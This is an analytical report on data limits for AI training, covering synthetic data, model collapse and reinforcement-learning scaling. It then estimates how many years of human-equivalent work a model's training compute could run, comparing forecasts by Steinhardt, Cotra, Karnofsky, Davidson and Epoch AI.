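The next table shows the largest training run that each source would allow when added to 500 trillion tokens of web text, at 20 tokens per parameter. The calculation assumes that every token is worth as much as a text token and, like Epoch AI's central estimate, that the loss from discarding poor data cancels out the gain from repeating data.

| Added to web text | Extra tokens (trillion) | Largest run (FLOP) | Evidence of better text ability |
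|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7.5 × 10²⁸ | |
| A year's writing by 10,000 experts | 0.09 | 7.5 × 10²⁸ | Plausible for narrow skills |
| Transcribed speech | up to 30 | 8.4 × 10²⁸ | Should resemble other text |
| Biological sequences | tens | 8–10 × 10²⁸ | Unknown |
| A year's recordings of a million workers | 216 | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | Unknown |
| Images and video | 440 | 2.7 × 10²⁹ | Spatial reasoning only, in small models |
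| Closed platforms and messaging apps | 2,000 | 1.9 × 10³⁰ | Should resemble text of lower quality |

Images and video are the only large source of data that developers can already use widely, but the calculation is misleading for them. The run of 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model with 47 trillion parameters on 940 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, of which only about 11 would be text. If images and video teach the model nothing about language, its text ability would improve only as much as if the model were made 1.9 times larger and trained on the same text.

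The compute for that run would still be enough for 2,800 trillion tokens of inference, compared with 1,500 trillion for a run on text alone. Adding images to a training run can therefore nearly double the amount of inference its compute could support, even if the model is hardly any better at the tasks it is used for.

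## Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

A developer that runs short of human text can use compute to generate more data. A model trained only on its own unfiltered output would learn nothing new, so every method of generating data needs an outside source of information.

### Turning compute into data

To rewrite existing text, the developer gives a model (the generator) a web page and asks it to restate the content in another form, such as an encyclopaedia entry or a set of questions and answers. A program discards garbled outputs, and the developer mixes the rest with ordinary text for training. The facts come from the original page, although the generator may add claims of its own, correct or not.

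A model can also write problems and many attempted solutions to each. A program checks the attempts, for example by running the code, and the developer trains on those that pass. The new information comes from the checker. If one attempt in eight passes, picking it out supplies three bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one item among eight.

Distillation, described earlier as a way to make models cheaper to run, takes its information from a stronger model. It helps a company catch up with a competitor or shrink its own best model, but it does little to improve the best model.

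In reinforcement learning, the information comes from whatever scores the model's attempts, which could be a set of tests or a simulated environment, such as a website where an agent has to complete a purchase. Unlike simple filtering, reinforcement learning also lets the model learn from failures.

Developers combine these methods. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek built automated pipelines that write tasks with reference solutions and scoring rules, create environments for agents, and filter the results by quality and difficulty. It left its training algorithms unchanged and attributes essentially all the gains from post-training to having more varied and more checkable data.

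### Rewriting web text

The largest controlled study is Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter generator to rewrite pages from Common Crawl and to write new textbook chapters on topics taken from it. They varied the share of synthetic text in the training data and measured the loss on human writing.

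Models trained only on rewritten pages did no better than models trained on the original crawl. But with larger datasets, a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds original text reached the same loss with a fifth to a tenth of the training. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. Textbook chapters helped much less, and models trained on them alone did notably worse. Because the crawl was unfiltered, these results probably overstate the benefit of rewriting for a frontier developer, who would already have removed the worst pages.

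Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared training on rewritten text with training on a carefully filtered web dataset. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten. Across 12 tests, the filtered web text gave an average score of 13.8. Rewriting pages as tables gave 14.8 and rewriting them as maths problems gave 15.3, but several plainer kinds of paraphrase gave scores below 13.8.

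When Niklaus and colleagues varied the share of synthetic text, they got the best results at 60–80%, at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict human writing, which favours training on human writing, whereas Niklaus and colleagues used tests that often take the form of questions and answers. Their table format raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered scores on tests of everyday common sense. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from matching the format of the tests.

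Both teams found that very large generators were unnecessary. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter generator beat a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion one. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit above about a billion parameters. Varied output mattered more than following instructions reliably. One generator followed the instructions for maths problems every time, but 115 of its 1,000 outputs began with the same words. Another followed them less reliably but produced better training data, and its most common opening appeared only three times.

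Rewriting may also let developers use text that they now discard. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality dataset with rewritten low-quality pages, the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Villalobos and colleagues assume in their estimate of the text supply that developers discard 60–90% of web text, so the usable supply could grow considerably if rewriting worked at scale.

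Training on rewritten text doesn't always improve on training on real text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared further training of an existing model on 10 billion tokens of real text, rewritten text or a mixture. The average scores were 44.0% for real text, 44.1% for rewritten text and 43.9% for the mixture.

#### When text is scarce

None of these experiments limited the supply of original text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) gave models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters only a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of such text. They used reinforcement learning to train the generators of synthetic text to write well, stay faithful to the source and produce text useful for training the model. Whenever the model stopped improving, they retrained the generators to focus on what it had not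 yet learned.

Yu and Xiong's largest model had 4 billion distinct tokens to train on. Judging by nine tests, repeating them until the model stopped improving was as effective as one pass over 21.8 billion fresh tokens. Adding rewritten text raised this figure to 73.9 billion, 3.4 times as much. The gain for the smallest model was 5.2 times, but it fell to 2.1 times when they left out the special training for the models that generated the rewritten text.

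If rewriting made human text 3.4 times more useful at the frontier, the supply would rise from 300 trillion effective tokens to about 1,000 trillion. Demand growing 2.4-fold a year would use up the increase in about 17 months.

The true gain is probably smaller. Yu and Xiong started from an existing generator that had learned from far more than 4 billion tokens, so it could add knowledge that the source text lacked. Training the generator raised the share of its question-and-answer outputs that were faithful to the source from 35% to 96%, which limits this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A frontier developer's generators would have learned from the same web as the model trained on their output. The gains were also uneven. On HellaSwag, a test of completing descriptions of everyday events, rewriting closed only about 40% of the gap between repeated and fresh text for the largest model.

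#### Use in released models

Developers of open-weight models already use trillions of tokens of synthetic text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token dataset for which a data company generated over 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web pages. If all the generated tokens went into the dataset, it contained at most 12 trillion tokens of human text. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia applied five rewriting prompts to web pages just below its top quality tier and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens.

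*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained on several repeats of the best text and the synthetic text, without a large pool of medium-quality pages. The developers evidently expected repeated synthetic text to be more useful than new, medium-quality human text.

Translation can help train models in languages with little text. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia translated English documents into twelve Indic languages. Indic text, both synthetic and natural, made up 10% of a 100-billion-token training stage. Larger shares improved results further, but by less and less.

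### Model collapse

Synthetic data can also make models worse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on its output, and repeated this for several generations. The models became steadily worse at predicting real text, which the researchers called model collapse. Keeping a tenth of the original data made the decline much smaller.

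*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) explains collapse as a progressive loss of information about the real data. Suppose a phrase appears in one document in 1,000, and each model writes 1,000 documents for the next model to learn from. There is a 37% chance that none of the first model's documents contains the phrase. If none does, no later model can learn it.

In these experiments, synthetic data mostly replaced the real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers can prevent collapse, rather than just delay it, by keeping the real data and adding the synthetic data to it. A very simple model that estimates an average from a fixed number of measurements shows why. Suppose the first estimate, made from real data, has an expected squared error of 1.

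1. If synthetic measurements replace the real ones, they scatter around the first estimate. The second estimate inherits the first error and adds an equal one, for a total of 2. After k generations the error is k, and it grows without limit.
2. If the developer pools real and synthetic measurements, the new scatter affects only half the pool. This halves the added error and quarters its square, so the total is 1 + 1/4.
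3. The third generation adds 1/9, the fourth 1/16, and so on. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this reasoning to a wider class of statistical models. The example also shows that a model can avoid collapse without improving. The first estimate, from real data alone, is the best one, and the synthetic measurements only add noise. To improve a model, synthetic data has to add information from a checker or a better generator, or present the source in a form that is easier to learn from.

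*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that collapse can be worse in larger models. But it holds the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. A developer who has run out of real text is instead choosing between adding synthetic text and adding nothing. *Position* (2025) points out that the real share falls towards zero when data accumulates, and that a constant share of real data is sufficient to avoid collapse but not necessary.

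Later theory mostly supports keeping real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that developers can prevent collapse by collecting new real data in every generation and giving that data enough weight. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data replaces all real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

Kang and colleagues' experiments are more realistic, although they cover only one generation. Mixing rewritten text with the crawl caused no decline, and the researchers projected that a very large model trained on such a mixture would reach a lower loss than one trained on the crawl alone. The textbook chapters did cause some of the harm the theory predicts. Developers who keep their archives of human text and rewrite real documents therefore have little reason to expect outright collapse. They have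 less control over new web crawls, where machine-written pages are not labeled.

### How reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning started as a small addition to pretraining. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, which *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. This percentage is a share of chip time, which implies about 2.7 million chip-hours of pretraining. The share of FLOP was probably lower, because reinforcement learning uses chips less fully.

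OpenAI then increased this compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that post-training took more compute than pretraining for that coding model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts additional training and reinforcement learning at 85% of total compute. Composer 2.5 starts from an open model that another company pretrained, so its split is a poor guide to how a company that does its own pretraining would divide its compute.

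Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 chip-hours to measure what this compute achieves. They found that the pass rate on new problems of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B were 1, 90% of the gain would take nine times C_mid, and 99% would take 99 times C_mid.

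The curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. The curve's ceiling depended on the method. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

Longer forecasts are less certain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale both fitted the observed range almost perfectly. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to twice the compute, while those for coding and planning varied more. A developer can't use such a fit to predict what 100 times as much compute would achieve.

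Researchers also disagree about how a developer should divide a growing compute budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* concludes that reinforcement learning should take a larger share as the budget grows. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls, and pretraining takes the most compute. These results come from small models and simplified mathematics, so they can't determine the best split for a frontier company.

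Reinforcement learning needs no additional web text, but it works better on a well-pretrained model. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that reducing the pretraining loss improved performance after reinforcement learning. A shortage of text could therefore limit both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### How much information it provides

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. He estimates that each token of text provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. A reinforcement-learning attempt graded only as pass or fail provides at most one bit, however long it is. If attempts are 10,000 tokens long, pretraining provides 30,000 times as much information per token. For agents that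 write a million tokens per task, it provides 3 million times as much.

By this count, 10 million attempts would provide no more information than about 3 million tokens of text, or roughly 25 books. Ord suspects that models trained this way become very good at the tasks they practise but gain less general ability than they would from pretraining.

Ord also cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Ord adds that scoring partial success would provide more than one bit, and that information varies in value. For example, knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

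In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord uses separate evidence, two charts that OpenAI published with o1, to estimate that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match 100 times as much inference. In the charts, a hundredfold increase in inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

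Poor returns from reinforcement learning matter little while it uses little compute. If it grows tenfold from 1% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only 9%. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

A reader of the forum version of *How well does RL scale?* objected that low information per token can't by itself explain the shallow slope. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient, its curve would shift along the compute axis but keep the same slope. The slope changes only if efficiency falls during training. Ord agreed and suggested that longer attempts might partly explain the slope. R1's attempts grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows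 only ten times the steps, which would halve the slope.

Epoch AI doubts the measurement because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts contain few data points. It also notes that the slope depends on the training method. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the best method improved more than twice as steeply as a common older one. The 10,000-fold figure therefore only roughly describes OpenAI's early reasoning models, and later methods may have done much better.

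### Whether it creates new abilities

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that a model already has, its gains are limited by pretraining and therefore by the supply of text. Researchers often test whether it does so by giving the original model, before reinforcement learning, many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. *Slowdown After 2028* describes a 2025 experiment in which models trained with reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews many later studies that also favour the view that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities.

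*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that setting just the first two tokens of a model's answer could bring its performance close to that of the version trained with reinforcement learning.

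Other evidence suggests that models do learn something new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple skills lets a model combine them into solutions it couldn't reach before. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, it completes the task more than a third of the time. A user would see this as a new ability, even though each skill has only become more reliable.

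*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that had no detectable role early in training but a significant one by the end. Longer training may also help. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, accuracy seemed to have stopped improving at 30%, but another 2,000 steps raised it to 41%.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close a task is to the limit of the model's ability. When the model already succeeds sometimes, training mostly makes it more reliable, while near the limit it may produce new behaviour. If no attempt ever succeeds, a pass-or-fail score gives the model nothing to learn from, so a developer has to provide easier tasks that lead up to the hard ones.

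The experiments that favour the "existing abilities" view mostly used small models, short training and mathematics problems, so they are weak evidence about frontier models. Epoch AI thinks more reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that earlier versions couldn't do with any amount of inference. Even if reinforcement learning only made existing abilities reliable, it would be valuable, because few users can try a problem 400 times and recognise the right answer, and a model that succeeds the first time needs much less inference.

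### Inference as part of training

All these methods use inference to produce training data. If the generator is as large as the model in training, generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it. The total compute needed for generation depends on the relative sizes of the two models and on how many tokens the developer generates for each one it trains on.

| Method | Generator's size relative to the model in training | Tokens generated per token trained on | Generation compute relative to training compute |
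|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with a small generator | 1/100 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Rewriting with an equally large generator | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Keeping one attempt in ten | 1 | 10 | 330% |
| Distilling a model ten times larger | 10 | 1 | 330% |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks | 1 | 24 | 800% |

The last row uses the ratio implied by *Divergent Paths*, which includes tokens that the model reads. When a model rewrites a page, reading the source can double the figures.

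Rewriting text with small generators is very cheap. Niklaus and colleagues generated 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $60,000 per trillion tokens, while training a model the size of Grok 4 on a trillion tokens costs about $20 million. Dean projects that the leading company will use 20% of its compute to generate synthetic data in 2026. Rewriting with small generators couldn't use nearly that much, so the projection makes sense only if the company uses large generators or discards most of their output.

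Total FLOP also doesn't show how compute is divided within reinforcement learning. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) separates the compute for generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the results. With a fixed budget, a larger model can make fewer attempts or fewer updates, so two runs with the same total can involve very different amounts of inference. Companies also use inference to prepare for training. Cursor, for instance, uses earlier versions of Composer to set up and test the environments in which later versions are trained.

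A company that generates attempts on separate chips, as Khatri and colleagues did, could switch those chips to serving customers when demand rises and back when it falls. Generating training data counts as research, so a developer short of text can devote more of its compute to research even as more of its chips run inference.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between the supply of text and how much work a model's training compute could support. If reinforcement learning used as much compute as a pretraining pass over 300 trillion tokens, the combined compute could run the model on 1,800 trillion tokens, compared with 900 trillion for the pretraining compute alone, without any more human text.

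## From a training run to years of human work

The chips that trained a model can also run it. Forecasters use this to estimate how much work the first human-level AI systems could do. They calculate the training overhang, which is how much a model could run with the amount of compute used to train it, and express it in years of thought at human speed.

### Three tokens of running for each token of training

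In the worked example at the start, the size of the model cancelled out and only the amount of training text mattered. For N parameters and D training tokens, the number of tokens that the training compute could pay for is

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the same compute would run it over 900 billion.

To convert tokens into years, a forecaster has to choose a speed for human thought. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, chose 380 words a minute in 2023, which is Korba's measurement of inner speech and is close to reading and listening speeds. At four tokens for every three words, that is about 500 tokens a minute. A continuous year of thought (8,760 hours) is 263 million tokens, and a working year (2,000 hours) is 60 million. GPT-3's 900 billion tokens equal about 3,400 continuous years, or 15,000 working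 years.

This speed is a judgement call. People think in fragments, and Korba estimated that the same thoughts written as full sentences would come to about 4,200 words a minute, so a model that reasons in full sentences might have to write that much to match a minute of human thought. The table applies different speeds to a model trained on 300 trillion tokens, roughly the effective stock of human text.

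| Human activity | Words per minute | Tokens per minute | Continuous years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 213 | 8.0 million |
| Reading | 300 | 400 | 4.3 million |
| Thinking in fragments | 380 | 500 | 3.4 million |
| Thinking, expanded into sentences | 4,200 | 5,600 | 0.3 million |

Steinhardt also suspected that 1.5 or even 2 tokens per word would be more realistic than 1.33. At 2 tokens per word, the estimated years of human work fall by about a third.

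The 3D relation counts operations, not chip time. Chips usually run less efficiently when a model generates text than when it is trained, so using up the overhang would take them longer than the training did. Long contexts would also increase the computation needed for each token.

### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

Steinhardt wanted to know what a large model trained in 2030 would be like. He estimated its overhang in four steps.

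1. He took 10²⁸ FLOP as the training compute. This is the geometric mean of two forecasts, 4.7 × 10²⁸ from Besiroglu and colleagues, who extrapolated from over 500 earlier models, and 2.3 × 10²⁷ from the forecasting site Metaculus. It is about 33,000 times GPT-3's training compute.
2. In compute-optimal training, text grows with the square root of compute. The square root of 33,000 is about 180, and 180 times GPT-3's overhang is 620,000 years.
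3. GPT-3 was about four times too large for its compute. A model a quarter of the size could have trained on four times as much text, so he multiplied by 4 and got 2.5 million years.
4. He lowered this to 1.8 million years because developers might run short of text.

Applying 20 tokens per parameter directly to 10²⁸ FLOP gives 183 trillion tokens and 2.1 million years. That is a little below Steinhardt's 2.5 million, mainly because GPT-3 was 3.4 times too large by this rule rather than four times.

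Uncertainty about compute alone gave him a range of 0.8 to 9 million years. The middle half of the Metaculus forecasts covered a factor of about 130 in compute, which becomes a factor of 11 in years because years scale with the square root of compute. After allowing for uncertainty about data, he widened the range to between 0.4 and 10 million years. This range is meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true value, but he thought it was probably too narrow.

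#### The adjustment for data

For a lower bound, Steinhardt assumed that developers could use only high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and Wikipedia. He calculated from Villalobos and colleagues' 2022 forecast that datasets would then grow eightfold by 2030. With the factor of 4 for GPT-3's size, that gives 9.6 trillion tokens, or 110,000 years. Llama 3 had passed this bound by 2024, with 15 trillion training tokens, or 170,000 years.

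For an upper bound, he supposed that developers would train on synthetic data. In his example, a model writes 32 solutions to each problem and the developer trains on five of them, so the model writes 6.4 tokens for every token used in training. Writing those tokens takes 6.4 forward passes, and the backward pass takes as much compute as two more. The total is equivalent to 8.4 forward passes per training token, compared with 3 for ordinary text.

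Each training token then takes 2.8 times as much compute. A developer with a fixed budget would shrink the model and the dataset each by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.7. The same compute could run this smaller model on 1.7 times as many tokens, so the overhang would grow 300-fold instead of 180-fold.

Steinhardt settled on 100-fold growth as his central estimate, with a range of 12-fold to 200-fold. But 3,400 × 4 × 100 is 1.36 million years, not the 1.8 million he reported, which would require about 130-fold growth. He doesn't explain the difference, which is small compared with the width of his range but about as large as the whole adjustment for data.

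#### How long the work would take

Steinhardt expected models in 2030 to think about five times as fast as people, and concluded that the model could do its 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. That doesn't follow from the training compute, because chips that run each copy five times faster can run only a fifth as many copies. If the chips work as efficiently as they did in training, they would take as long to do this work as they took to train the model. If training took longer than 2.4 months, the company would need more chips to finish the work in that time.

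Elsewhere he calculates this correctly. He assumes that a training run lasts at most 1.2 years, divides 1.8 million years by 1.2, and finds that the training chips could run 1.5 million copies at human speed.

A company could also run each copy faster by spreading it over more chips. Steinhardt estimated that this could make each copy 25 times faster while cutting total output to a fifth. Copies that already thought at five times human speed would then think at 125 times human speed, but the overhang would shrink from 1.8 million years to 360,000.

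### The forecast with newer inputs

Epoch AI expects a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to be feasible by 2030, which is twenty times as large as the run Steinhardt assumed. If compute-optimal, it would use 820 trillion tokens, giving an overhang of 9 million years, or 41 million working years.

Epoch AI expects electricity to be the first constraint to limit training runs. It estimates that a company could spread a run over several sites with a combined 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. With enough data, the overhang would be between 3 million and 29 million years, again only a tenfold range from a hundredfold range in compute.

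A limited supply of text could lower the result. If training stops at 300 trillion tokens, the overhang is 3.4 million years, or 15 million working years. The developer could still use all 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but only by training a model with 111 trillion parameters on 2.7 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7, so the largest model of 2030 would be nearly as undertrained.

This cap needs a correction because the 300 trillion tokens already include the value of repeating text. If a developer gets that value from five passes over 100 trillion distinct tokens, the chips process 500 trillion tokens. The overhang depends on the number of tokens processed, so in this case it is 5.7 million years.

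The low end of Epoch AI's own estimate of the data available in 2030, which includes images and video, is 400 trillion tokens. That would allow 4.6 million years of human work. Having more than 820 trillion tokens would make no difference to a compute-optimal run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, because compute would become the limit.

With these newer inputs, the overhang is about two to five times Steinhardt's central estimate, which is still within his range. The twentyfold increase in compute has a limited effect because the overhang grows with the square root of compute and text is in short supply.

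### How the training method changes the result

The table shows how a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP changes as the developer divides the compute differently. In the last two rows, half of the compute goes to reinforcement learning.

| Training method | Pretraining tokens (trillion) | Parameters (trillion) | Overhang (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 820 | 41 | 9.3 |
| Overtrained, 100 tokens per parameter | 1,830 | 18 | 21 |
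| Undertrained, 300 trillion tokens | 300 | 111 | 3.4 |
| Half reinforcement learning, compute-optimal pretraining | 580 | 29 | 13 |
| Half reinforcement learning, 300 trillion tokens | 300 | 56 | 6.8 |

For a fixed amount of compute, the overhang grows with the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. Overtraining by a factor of 5 therefore multiplies the overhang by 2.2, but the developer would then need six times the effective stock of human text.

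Two models with the same overhang can differ greatly in quality. Training a model with 3 trillion parameters on 300 trillion tokens would take 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and training one with 111 trillion parameters on the same number of tokens would take 37 times as much. Both have an overhang of 3.4 million years, but the larger model would do better work.

If reinforcement learning takes a share s of all training compute, the overhang is 3D ÷ (1 − s), where D counts only pretraining tokens. A share of 85%, like that of Composer 2.5's later training, multiplies the overhang by almost seven.

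This is because each token used for an update takes more compute. Under the simplest accounting described earlier, the compute for one such token would be enough to run the model over five tokens. For the long tasks in *Divergent Paths*, it would be enough for 27.

A wasteful training method therefore produces a larger overhang. *Slowdown After 2028* describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on only 1,000 worked solutions brought models to about the level of models trained with reinforcement learning. If a developer could use this kind of fine-tuning to replace reinforcement learning that took half of a model's training compute, the overhang would halve, but the model would be about as good and the company's chips could run just as many copies. So comparing the overhang of models trained in different ways can mislead.

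Distillation can also raise the figure. With the compute that trained a large model, a distilled version a tenth of the size could process ten times as many tokens as the large model could.

### Why other forecasters got larger numbers

Steinhardt noted that Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, then both at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had estimated similar quantities and got larger numbers. He guessed this was mainly because he had allowed for the shortage of text. But that allowance lowered his estimate by less than a third, while some of the other estimates are more than a hundred times his.

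Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. She started from the computing power of the human brain and used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses in a subjective second, the time in which it processes as much as a person does in one second. Cotra's central estimate was about 10¹⁶ FLOP. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience the model needs for each useful data point. The rest of the formula, K × P^α, is the number of data points a model with P parameters needs.

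Dividing the training compute by F gives the overhang in seconds, H × K × P^α, which is the length of the model's training experience. The compute needed to run the model cancels out, as it does in the 3D relation. There is no factor of 3 because the formula has no separate term for the backward pass.

Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, while learning to run a research project might take months of experience for each lesson. She considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and her median for training compute ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP depending on the horizon. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, those medians imply overhangs of 32 million and 320 trillion years.

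Holden Karnofsky simplified Cotra's framework in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He assumed that a human-level system would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The training compute could then run the system for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Steinhardt quoted the estimate as 100 million years. Karnofsky wanted to show that human-level AI systems could soon rival humanity in numbers, noting that several hundred million copies working for a year would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

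*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses 10³⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for running, assuming 2020 algorithms for both. It concludes that about 10 trillion copies of such a system could run by the time anyone trained it. A training run of about four months would give that number of copies, and the overhang would be 3 trillion years.

The next table puts these estimates in comparable terms. The last column shows how much text a language model would have to train on to have an overhang of each size, assuming the 3D relation and 500 tokens a minute.

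| Estimate | Training FLOP | FLOP per second of human-speed thought | Continuous years | Implied training text (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 10²⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 million | 160 |
| Cotra, shortest horizons | 10³¹ | 10¹⁶ | 32 million | 2,800 |
| Karnofsky | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 300 million | 28,000 |
| Davidson | 10³⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 3 trillion | 280 million |

Karnofsky's estimate is about 170 times Steinhardt's. He assumes 100 times as much training compute, which accounts for a factor of 10 because the overhang grows with the square root of training compute. Most of the rest comes from his assumption that the model needs very little compute to run. A compute-optimal language model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run at human speed, 15 times what he assumed. Its overhang would be 21 million years. Steinhardt made the same adjustment and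 got 18 million.

Karnofsky described 10¹⁴ as a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, which is true of her estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁵. Her estimate for a transformative model was 10¹⁶, which would reduce the yield of Karnofsky's training run to 3 million years. His headline number therefore depends heavily on how much compute he assumes a model needs to run.

The estimates by Cotra and Davidson are large instead because long horizons multiply the compute needed for training without increasing the compute needed to run the model. A model trained this way would spend most of its training acting and waiting for results, so the last column shouldn't be read as a demand for web pages. It would still need experience from sources such as simulated environments or real tasks. Davidson lists the lack of data and environments among the limitations of his model, and notes that they could slow progress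 if they take a long time to build up.

Davidson reaches a similar answer to Steinhardt's by starting from an actual language model. In Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023), he assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over four months, or 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A compute-optimal model trained with that much compute uses about 10¹² FLOP per token. The training chips could therefore process 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 tasks at ten tokens a second each. Over four months, they would do about 114,000 years of work at 500 tokens a minute, compared with Steinhardt's estimate of 130,000 years for GPT-4.

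He then supposed that each of the next two generations would have ten times the parameters and data of the one before, which would raise the number of simultaneous tasks to tens of millions. The second model would need 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and 1,000 trillion tokens, more than three times the effective stock of human text. His two estimates use the same method and differ because he made different assumptions about how much training a human-level system needs.

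Davidson warns that if training a human-level system took less than 10²⁸ FLOP, a company might be unable to run enough copies to speed up research significantly. At his figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run one copy, 10²⁸ FLOP would be enough for only 32,000 years of work.

Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (2023), gave another reason for a lower count. In his example, the training chips could produce 40 million tokens a second, but the first systems able to automate AI research might need 1,000 tokens of reasoning to match one second of a researcher's work. The chips would then do the work of 40,000 people, rather than the 4 million implied by ten tokens per second of human work. He still considered this a dramatic increase, since AI companies then employed only hundreds of people on such research.

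### Training compute up to 2026

Steinhardt's forecast implies that the compute used in the largest training runs would grow 2.8-fold a year, from GPT-3's level in 2020 to 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030. Actual growth has been faster. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the trend is 4.6-fold a year, and the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. On Steinhardt's path, the largest run at that date would have used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

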